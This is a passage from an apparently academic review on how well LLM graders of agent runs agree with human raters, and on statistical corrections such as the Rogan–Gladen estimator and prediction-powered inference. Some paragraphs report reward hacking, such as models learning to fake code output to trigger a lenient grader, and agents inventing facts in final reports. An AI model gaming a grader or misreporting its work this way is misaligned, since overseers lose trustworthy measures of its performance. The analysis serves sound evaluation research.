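Here rᵢ is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. If the grader adds the same amount b to every reward in a group, the mean also rises by b, so the error cancels and (rᵢ + b) − (μ + b) = rᵢ − μ. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward in the group by the same positive number has no effect either.

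GPT-4o could therefore score every run of a task a full level too high without affecting what the agent learns from it. Gu and colleagues say that learning depends mainly on the order of the runs within a group, and they take the high rank correlation as evidence that GPT-4o ranks the runs correctly.

Errors cancel only when every run in the group shares them. The table shows invented scores, excluding the format reward, for four attempts at one task, the group size used in *Mobile-R1*.

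| Scores | Runs A, B, C, D | Mean absolute difference | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2, 2, 2, 3 | – | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Grader one level too high on every run | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1.00 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Grader one level too high on A only | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.25 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Grader too high on A, too low on D | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

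Training on the scores with the largest average gap does no harm, but training on those with the smallest teaches the agent to repeat run A, which was no better than B or C. Two scores that are each off by one level are enough to make training discourage the best run. All of these errors are the size that Gu and colleagues found in 30% of their sample.

Dividing by σ makes the problem worse when the runs are nearly tied. If all four runs deserve a 2, a single mistaken 3 gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect run among three complete failures. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses a similar amplification for fractional rewards, though it describes the result as a worst case. A grader that gives every run the same score doesn't help either, even if its scores are close to the raters' on average. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a constant score adds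 no information about which run in the group was better.

If a real grader's errors are independent, each run keeps its own error minus the group's average error, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) sets out. With four runs, that removes only a quarter of the error variance. Runs of the same task probably share some error, because a confusing task can mislead a grader on every attempt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of graders used to train language models, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question. Even with that correlation, much of the error was specific to each attempt.

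The rank correlation of 0.92 doesn't show how well the grader ranks four attempts at one task by the same agent. It comes from runs chosen to span the whole scale, while those attempts will often be close in quality.

Random errors that survive normalisation tend to average out over many groups, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that they mostly slow learning. Errors that an agent can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that was accurate except that it passed every answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. When it was "python", they learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Egashira and colleagues found that training could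 collapse even when the grader wrongly passed very few answers at the start. A validation sample from before training would contain few of the answers that trigger the error, so the average gap measured on it would be small.

GPT-4o's rubric in *Mobile-R1* may have left room for something similar, because it suggests a higher score for a valuable attempt at a complex task, even an unfinished one. An agent might then learn to make its failures look promising. The raters used the same rubric and could have been just as generous. The paper gives no sign that training went wrong in this way. In the last stage, the share of 500 human-annotated trajectories that the agent executed entirely correctly rose from 29.4% to 30.6%. That gain of six trajectories suggests that the reward did no serious harm, but it is too small to show that the reward was accurate. Most of the evidence about harm from grader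 errors comes from mathematics and code, and Gupta and Joshi found no study of how such errors affect the training of agents that act over many steps.

### Uses that a modest check supports

Defenders of small validation studies can fairly reply that a small check is enough when the grader is put to limited use. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) endorses its grader only for aggregate comparisons. On 50 answers, the grader made one wrong pass and one wrong failure, so its success rate matched the raters'. The paper also rests its main conclusions on other evidence, including completion rates and an analysis of the agents' traces. The same 50 answers would only weakly support trusting the grader on individual successes, because the raters found just seven successes and the grader missed one of them.

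The errors in *iOSWorld* were almost as evenly balanced. Of the 148 criteria on which the grader and the raters disagreed, the grader was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports an average gap of only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, across 1,080 rubric items from 100 trajectories. But in the most common disagreement, the grader gave a 2 and the raters gave a 1, so the benchmark's averages are probably a little high. This wouldn't change a ranking of agents if the grader were equally lenient with all of them.

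The size of the difference a developer wants to detect matters as much as the size of the gap. In *iPrefBench*, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 47.7% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on 39.2%. Grading errors on about 3% of runs would probably not reverse that 8.5-point lead unless they strongly favoured one agent. They could easily reverse Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's 1.5-point lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash, which amounts to two tasks. On unstated needs in *MapSatisfyBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.015, barely more than the grader's average error, so that lead is reliable only if the grader's errors affect both agents equally.

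A modest check also supports using a grader to decide which runs people should read first, as long as they read some of the runs it rated highly too. *PAST-Bench* (2026) similarly treats its grader as a way to scale up scoring rather than a replacement for human judgement. The grader came within 0.5 of the average human score on 91.7% of 48 samples, but within 0.25 on only 68.8%.

A small average gap on a few dozen runs does not show whether a particular run succeeded, rule out rare serious failures, or justify long training against the grader. For training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring wrong passes and wrong failures on the model's own outputs at the start and end, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. For *Mobile-R1*, that would mean repeating the blind check on runs from the last training steps, including extra runs that GPT-4o scored 4.

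## The case for judging graders by how much people disagree

People who score the same agent runs often disagree on a tenth or a fifth of them, so a grader that matched one rater perfectly would still disagree with the next. A second view of what makes a grader trustworthy is that it only needs to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. The agreement required then depends on the task. A grader that agrees with raters on 80% of runs is poor if the raters agree with each other on 98%, but about as good as anyone could expect if they agree on 80%.

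The simplest way to apply the standard is to compare the grader's agreement with the majority label against the average agreement between two raters. This favours the grader, because a majority label is wrong less often than one person's label. Suppose three raters each judge 90% of runs correctly and make their errors independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of runs, while their majority is right on 97%. A grader that was right on 84% of runs would also agree with the majority 82% of the time. It would seem to match the raters while making 60% more errors than any of them.

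### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by comparing the grader and each rater with the same people. They recommend using at least three raters and having each of them score 50 to 100 items. Applied to agent runs, their test has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater and measure how well the grader matches the others on each run. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as the grader.
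2. Measure how well the left-out rater matches those same people.
3. Calculate ρ_f, the share of runs on which the grader did at least as well as the left-out rater, and ρ_h, the share on which the rater did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the grader's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate is the share of raters against whom the grader succeeds, and the grader passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

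The fourth step uses a paired t-test. Let v be 1 on a run where the rater did better, −1 where the grader did better and 0 for a tie. Then:

t = (v̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where v̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of v over n runs. A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the grader. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves the most money.

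The allowance, ε, can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 runs the left-out rater did better on 12, the grader did better on 8, and they tied on 80. Then v̄ is 0.04 and s is about 0.45. With an ε of 0.2, t is about −3.6 and the grader wins, even though the rater did better on more runs. With an ε of 0.1, t is about −1.3 and the grader doesn't win. In the paper's experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Developers should choose the allowance before they see the results.

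Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, none of which contained agent runs. At least one model passed on nine of the ten, but the results varied by dimension. On images of skin lesions, for example, every model passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

A model can pass this test even when its scores are only weakly correlated with the human ones. The model Mistral-v3 did so when scoring the factual consistency of machine-written summaries. Human raters had given 89% of the summaries the top mark, and Mistral-v3 passed by giving similarly lopsided scores, although their correlation with the human scores across the whole dataset was only 0.12. An agent grader that approved almost everything could pass in the same way if the tasks were easy. Calderon and colleagues propose correcting for this by giving rare labels more weight.

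### The WebVoyager grader in 2024 and 2025

*WebVoyager* (2024), a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites, used an early example of a grader that seemed to agree with people about as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4V read the agent's final answer and screenshots and decided whether the task was done. On 300 tasks, it agreed with the human label 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Three people had rated the same runs, and the kappa among them was also 0.7 (Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two raters).

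This comparison favoured the grader because the raters' kappa measured their agreement before they discussed their disagreements, while the grader's kappa measured its agreement with the labels they settled on afterwards. The paper doesn't report the grader's false positive rate (the share of failed runs that it passes), but the grader's agreement, kappa and success rate together imply a rate of roughly 20%.

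Two graders can have almost the same kappa and still give the same agent different success rates. Replacing GPT-4V with GPT-4o raised the grader's kappa only slightly, to 0.72, but GPT-4o was more lenient, passing the agent on 63.0% of tasks compared with 57.1% for GPT-4V.

A year later, the WebVoyager grading method did worse on newer agents and tasks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people label the runs of six agents. The method agreed with the human labels on 73.9% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 78.7% when it used o4-mini, a reasoning model.

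Xue and colleagues found two main causes. The grader often accepted final answers in which the agent reported things that had not happened, so it passed runs that had failed. It also received every screenshot at once, and its agreement with people fell as runs got longer. The original agent could take at most 15 steps, while runs by OpenAI's Operator often exceeded 100 screenshots.

The tasks had also become harder. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

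Xue and colleagues built a replacement called WebJudge. It lists the task's key requirements, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and then judges the run from the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. It never reads the agent's final answer, so the agent can't mislead it that way, but WebJudge also can't check whether the agent gave the user the right information. With o4-mini, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs.

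### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier reads the final answer and checks it against the screenshots. A model first writes a rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the trajectory. In early versions, a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call, and Rosset and colleagues found that it chose lenient criteria that the agent could meet.

Models also added requirements to early rubrics that were not in the task. One task asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, but the early rubric also required ticket prices and web links. The agent failed with 5 of 9 points under that rubric and passed with 5 of 6 under the improved one. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the gain in kappa during development to better rubrics.

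The process score counts each mistake once. In one run, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong singer but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The run still fails on outcome because the user gets the wrong answer.

The verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each as evidence, so a screenshot that matters for only one criterion is less likely to be overlooked in a long run. It scores the rubric once from the agent's text and actions and again with the screenshots, and differences between the two scores can expose invented claims. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved image captioning by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8%. The verifier also checks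 for side effects that the user never asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. These steps take many model calls, such as 65 for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

### Results on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues released their human labels, which cover both process and outcome, as CUAVerifierBench. All the runs come from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on the WebTailBench benchmark, and outside raters managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with two raters per run and a third to break ties. The table compares three graders with the outcome labels. It gives wrong passes as a share of the runs that people marked as failures, and wrong failures as a share of the runs that people marked as passes.

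| Grader and model | In-house: kappa | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Outside: kappa | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

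In its usual form, the WebVoyager grader passed at least 45% of failed runs, and WebJudge passed at least 22%. Part of the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its newer model. Giving the WebVoyager grader the same model cut its wrong passes on the in-house runs from 45% to 10% but raised its wrong failures from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier still had the highest kappa on both sets, which supports the researchers' view that its design matters too.

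Neither set gives an entirely fair comparison, though. The researchers developed the Universal Verifier on the in-house runs. For the outside runs, according to a caption in the paper's appendix, the labels are the ones raters gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. Those labels favour it over the other two graders, whose verdicts the raters never saw.

The WebVoyager grader's decline can't be attributed to one cause, because the agent, the tasks and the grader's own model all changed after 2024. The raters' standards probably changed too, since Rosset and colleagues count a single invented fact as grounds for failure and failed 8 of 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's raters had passed. The share of successful runs also fell, from 59% for the original agent to well under a third on the outside set, which tends to lower kappa even when a grader's error rates stay the same.

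The method can still work well elsewhere. *TeleGen* (2026) used WebVoyager to test machine-written web applications and had one person judge 60 of the runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person and the grader agreed on 54 (90%), with a kappa of 0.80. The sample had 30 passes and 30 failures, but the grader passed about three-quarters of all runs. Reweighting to that mix gives a false positive rate of about 20%, well below 45%, although the estimate depends on only two wrong passes. Because there was only one rater, we can't compare this agreement with agreement between people.

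### Does the Universal Verifier match human agreement?

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their grader "agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other". For outcomes, they compare the grader's kappa of 0.58 with kappas of 0.53 to 0.57 between raters. But the 0.58 comes from labels that the raters gave after seeing the grader's verdict. The next table separates the labels given before and after raters saw the verdict. Its second column shows a kappa of 0.63 for the grader, rather than 0.58, because that column uses one set of verdicts instead of an average over three runs of the grader.

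| Outcome labels, outside set | Raters had not seen the verdict | Raters had seen the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and raters: agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Grader and raters: kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Wrong passes | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong failures | 62% | 35% |
| Two raters: agreement | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Two raters: kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |

On the blind labels, the claim holds for raw agreement (79% versus 79.6%) but not for kappa (0.39 versus 0.57). With about 100 runs, the 95% intervals for the two kappas are roughly 0.16 to 0.62 and 0.41 to 0.73, so the study leaves parity on outcomes unresolved.

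The published rates also imply that the raters labeled about 30 runs as successes before seeing the verdicts and about 17 afterward. The grader had passed about 11 of the runs in each group. Its kappa rose almost entirely because raters changed their labels from success to failure on runs it had failed. Some of those changes corrected real mistakes, as in the Porsche example, but they can't count as independent support for the grader.

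The low rate of wrong passes holds up better on the blind labels, where it is 5%. Developers who want to keep failed runs out of their training data may care mainly about this rate. If the blind labels are right, though, the same grader would be a poor choice for measuring an agent's success rate, because it passed about 15 runs while the raters passed about 30.

### When people agree less, the bar falls

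The Universal Verifier meets the standard on process. Its blind kappa was 0.43, while the raters' kappa with one another was 0.45 on yes-or-no judgements and 0.36 on rubric scores of at least 0.8. Even so, it failed 32% of the runs the raters passed and passed 23% of those they failed. It met the standard mainly because the raters often disagreed with one another about how well an agent had worked.

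The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. With three raters and pass-or-fail verdicts, if the two remaining raters disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the grader and the left-out rater tie. *Beyond correlation* (2024) similarly points out that random labels can't do worse than people on items where two people disagree. The more often raters disagree, the fewer items there are on which the grader can do worse than the left-out rater.

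In the extreme case, three raters and a grader all label 100 runs by coin flip. The grader beats each rater as often as it loses, so v̄ is about 0 and s is about 0.5. With an ε of 0.2, t is about −4, and the grader usually passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that weak raters can make a model look good. They recommend always reporting rater agreement. When agreement is low, they recommend using more items and an ε of at most 0.1. Disagreement also makes the comparison noisier, so a grader that is only slightly better than unreliable raters may need many more runs to pass.

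Some of the same researchers later developed a version that doesn't require every rater to score every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by 10%, so the mixed panel's alpha is allowed to fall 0.01 below the human panel's when the human alpha is 0.9, and 0.08 below when it is 0.2.

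In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random never passed the test when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. They therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. This minimum keeps random models from passing, but it is low for a grader whose individual verdicts will matter.

They also had one dataset with known correct answers, a set of labelled photographs, so they could check whether the graders that passed were as accurate as people. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. People were 94% accurate on these photographs, so the result is good evidence for the test when raters are reliable, but it doesn't show how the test behaves on long agent runs where people often disagree. AltRA-Test also couldn't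 be used on most of the outside labels in CUAVerifierBench, because it needs three labels per run and most of those runs have two. The original test can work with two raters, but Calderon and colleagues consider it less reliable that way.

*Beyond correlation* recommends grouping items by how certain the human labels are. In its results, agreement between people and models seemed to improve as the human labels became more certain. But where people were nearly unanimous, they agreed with one another far more than the models agreed with them. For agent graders, this would mean reporting agreement separately for runs where the raters were unanimous and runs where they were split. A grader that often fails to match unanimous raters has a problem that the overall comparison can hide.

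### Equal kappa with different errors

Kappa between two raters also doesn't measure the direction of errors. When two raters disagree about a run, neither is the reference, so the disagreement can't be classed as a wrong pass or a wrong failure. A grader's errors can all be of one kind, such as wrong passes, and its kappa can still equal the one between the raters.

On the in-house runs, WebJudge with o4-mini had a kappa of 0.44 and the WebVoyager grader with GPT-5.2 had a kappa of 0.43, so kappa would not help a developer choose between them. But WebJudge passed more of the failed runs (22% against 10%), and the WebVoyager grader failed more of the successful ones (44% against 33%).

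One-sided errors also matter more when there are many runs. If different people label different runs, a strict rater's errors partly offset a lenient one's. But a single grader applies the same bias to every run, so the resulting error in the success rate doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows.

### Improving the tasks and criteria first

One could reply that low human agreement often comes from faulty tasks, and that developers should fix the tasks before using human agreement as a standard. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two people check all 643 WebVoyager tasks. Many were ambiguous. One task was to "book" a hotel, though its author apparently wanted the agent only to find one, so raters could reasonably disagree about an agent that stopped before paying. Other tasks depended on dates that had passed or on which shops were open at that moment.

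The researchers rewrote the tasks, named the website for each one and gave raters explicit success criteria. Raters then agreed on 95.9% of verdicts for OpenAI's Operator. If each rater passed about 68.6% of the runs, Operator's overall success rate, that agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the original raters. The agent and the raters had also changed, so clearer tasks may not explain the whole increase. But a grader with 85.3% agreement would no longer look as reliable as a person when compared with raters who agree this closely.

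Written criteria don't always produce this much agreement. The outside raters in CUAVerifierBench disagreed on about a fifth of outcomes, even though they had practised beforehand and could see the rubric. Criteria can also produce agreement by settling a question that users would answer differently. Suppose an agent can't finish a task on the website the user named, so it completes the task correctly on another site. Akkil and colleagues count that as a failure, while Rosset and colleagues count it as a success. Raters trained on either rule could agree almost perfectly with one another, but a grader that matched one group would be wrong about every such run by the other group's rule.

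## The case for measuring a grader's errors and correcting its scores

A grader can agree with human raters as well as they agree with each other and still misstate an agent's success rate or favour one agent over another. Supporters of correction therefore argue that no level of agreement justifies using raw scores. They would still use a biased grader, but they would measure its errors on a random sample of human-labelled runs and use those errors to correct its totals. Arawjo is the strictest, calling the correction mandatory however high the agreement is.

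One of Arawjo's examples uses 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six language models scored every essay, and the average of their scores agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, usually considered "substantial". A standard test on the models' scores found that quality differed between topics (p = 0.0002), but the same test on the raters' scores found no difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. A correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic removed the false finding (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, the test found a difference 5% of the time, about the rate its threshold allows. Testing only the human-scored essays avoided false findings just as well, so the example shows that raw scores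 can mislead but doesn't show that the grader is useful.

### Correcting a success rate

Some of the runs that a grader passes are real successes and some are failures it wrongly passed. If θ is the true success rate, the observed pass rate p is:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

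θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If a grader passes 46% of an agent's runs, and its sensitivity and specificity measured against human labels are 0.83 and 0.80, the corrected success rate is (0.46 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.63, or about 41%. With 413 successes and 587 failures in 1,000 runs, the grader would pass about 343 of the successes and 117 of the failures. That is 460 runs in total, which matches the original 46%.

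The same grader overstates low success rates and understates high ones. It would pass 26% of runs from an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, and 77% from one that succeeds 90% of the time. Wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs cancel out at a true success rate of 54%. Raw scores therefore make agents look more alike than they are, even when the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

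The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to success. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, and at J = 0 the correction is undefined. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report such a case from a company's food-ordering agent. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Passing everything gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so J is 0 and the pass rate holds no information about the true rate. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. In another set of 220 conversations, the language model scoring them noted suspected bugs in 125, but the check didn't use those notes. The company would have to connect the check to the model's notes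 before any correction could work.

### How precise the corrected rate is

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the pass rate and the grader's error rates come from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these sources of error in one formula:

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of graded runs, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The labelled sample has m₁ runs that people passed and m₀ that they failed. Grading more runs shrinks only the first term.

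For the grader in the example, 1,000 graded runs and 200 randomly chosen human-labelled runs give a corrected success rate of 41%, with a 95% margin of about 10 points either side. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 7 points. Even unlimited automated grading would only reduce the corrected margin to about 9 points, so a developer who wanted only this success rate would do better to use the human labels alone.

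Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is better than using human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the correction helps only when the success rate is around the middle of the scale. None of the seven models they tested as graders met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons. Some agent graders also meet the condition. With the error rates that Ma and colleagues measured for Qwen 3.5-397B and a 44% success rate, 100 human labels plus unlimited automated grading would be equivalent to about 127 human labels alone.

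Their paper also has an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is a poor guide for planning because its corrected rate is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the true rate were 50%, a 10-point interval would require about 640 labels with the same grader, compared with 384 using human labels alone.

The split between successes and failures in the labelled sample matters too. When the error rates are low, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest at about:

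m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) ]

For the example grader, this means 112 failures and 88 successes out of 200, close to the average of 118 and 82 in a random sample. The gain is larger when one kind of error is much more common than the other. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind and then choosing the split. Sampling to a set split is difficult because nobody knows which runs are successes until people have labelled them. Choosing runs by the grader's verdict instead would mean reweighting the measured error rates.

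With few human labels, correcting a good grader's scores can make its rankings worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots 100 times, each time using a different random tenth of the human votes for the correction. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw scores never gave the right order and the corrected scores gave it 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right 86% of the time and the corrected ones only 46%. The corrected scores were right more often (75% against 61%) only after they raised the labelled share to 40%. These results count against Arawjo's rule if the aim is only to rank systems, although a developer would need human labels to know whether correction would help or hurt.

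### Prediction-powered inference

A score from 0 to 100 has no sensitivity or specificity, but its average error is easy to measure. Prediction-powered inference averages the grader's scores over all N runs and adds the mean human-minus-grader difference from the m labelled runs:

estimate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/m) Σ (hⱼ − gⱼ)

If the grader averages 68 over 2,000 runs, and people score the labelled runs an average of 6 points lower than it does, the estimate is 62. The developer doesn't need to know why the grader is too generous, and the grader's errors can take any form. On pass-or-fail verdicts, the method gives the same answer as before, 41.3%. The example grader's wrong passes exceed its wrong failures by 4.7% of all runs, so the method subtracts 4.7 points from 46%.

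When the labelled runs are a small share of the total, the variance is approximately:

Var ≈ s_g²/N + s_d²/m

where s_g is the standard deviation of the grader's scores and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The size of the average difference doesn't appear, because the correction removes it, so a constant bias costs no precision but scatter does.

The formula can be solved for the number of labels, m. Suppose the human scores and the grader's scores both have a standard deviation of 25, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 12, and the developer wants a 95% margin of 3 points. The variance of the estimate must then be (3/1.96)² = 2.34. The 2,000 graded runs contribute 25²/2,000 = 0.31, which leaves 2.03 for the labelled sample, so m = 12²/2.03, or 71 labels. With human scores alone, the developer would need 267. If the differences had a standard deviation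 of 24, the developer would need 284 labels with the grader, more than without it.

A tuned version of the method avoids that outcome in large samples by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimate = mean human score of the labelled runs + λ × (grader's mean on unlabelled runs − grader's mean on labelled runs)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human scores, and with λ = 1 it is the basic method. The developer chooses the λ that minimises the variance, and this λ is close to 0 for a poor grader. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic method is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, unless the grader is perfect, and that the tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be. The table applies their formulas to the example grader, with 200 labelled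 runs and 1,000 others.

| Method | 95% margin around 41% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±9.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points |

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the sensitivity and specificity correction and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method. The tuned method did much better, but the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given slightly narrower intervals, about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. Graders this weak (J between 0.14 and 0.46) added nothing useful at that sample size.

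As Lee and colleagues emphasise, the sensitivity and specificity correction stays valid when the success rate changes, provided the grader's error rates don't. Suppose the example agent moves to easier tasks and succeeds on 70%. The grader now passes 64%. Correcting with the grader's sensitivity and specificity still gives 70%, but subtracting the old 4.7 points gives 59%. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels whenever the mix of runs changes.

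Both methods correct averages but leave individual scores unchanged. They can't identify which passes were wrong, so they don't help a developer who is choosing training runs one at a time or using each score as a reward.

### How many labels to collect

How much a grader helps depends on the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones, ρ². With the tuned method, m labels out of N runs are worth about:

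m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

labels used alone. The table turns this around to give the number of human labels that would match 200 used alone, which is enough for a margin of about 7 points on a success rate near 50%.

| ρ² | 1,000 runs graded | 10,000 runs graded | Unlimited grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 167 | 161 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 131 | 121 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 91 | 81 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 41 | 40 |

The last column is the floor, 200 × (1 − ρ²), that Kim (2026) derives in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Once the grader has scored enough items, only a better grader or more human labels can improve the estimate. Divekar (2026) found this on a search benchmark in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. Adding a language model's scores to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, equivalent to having about 48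 labelled queries. Scoring 60,000 queries gave almost the same standard error as scoring 3,000.

Arawjo suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2. With 30 labels and 300 graded runs, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 more labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each agent or version being compared and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. Thirty labels are enough to run the method, but even with the equivalent of 17 more, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 14 points.

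If a grader is more accurate on some kinds of run than on others, human labels help more on the kinds where it is less accurate. Kim's example has two groups of 500 runs, with a ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best split of human labels is 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels for the same precision, so the best split saves only about seven.

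### A length bias that hid an improvement

Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests and confidence intervals. In one demonstration, a student is building an app for practising job interviews. The app gives written feedback after each session, and the student adds rules to its prompt to make the writing plainer. A language model then gives the feedback from 60 sessions a score out of 25, with and without the rules.

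The raw scores show no benefit from the new rules. Feedback written under them scores 0.08 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student is ready to drop the rules, but first scores the feedback from 15 random sessions without knowing which version each piece came from. Agreement with the grader looks excellent, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of absolute agreement) of 0.83. Yet after correction, feedback written under the new rules scores 1.43 points higher, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, so the student has reason to keep them.

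The grader had given longer feedback higher scores, and plain writing made the feedback shorter. Arawjo built the synthetic data with a true improvement of 1.5 points and a length bias that almost cancelled it. Over 60 random draws of the data, with 15 labels per version, the corrected estimates averaged 1.46. But the correction reversed the verdict in only about 63% of the draws, so the student would have missed a real improvement in the rest.

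The correction worked because the student had human scores for both versions. If the student had measured a single average difference across the two versions together, the correction would have shifted both scores by the same amount and left the gap at −0.08.

### One correction for two agents

Suppose the example grader also scores a second agent, B, which succeeds on 30% of its runs. B's failures look more convincing than agent A's, perhaps because B writes confident final reports, so the grader's specificity on B is only 0.65. The grader passes 0.30 × 0.83 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 49.4% of B's runs. Correcting that pass rate with A's error rates gives an estimated success rate of (0.494 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.63, or about 47%.

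| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 41% | 30% |
| Grader's specificity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
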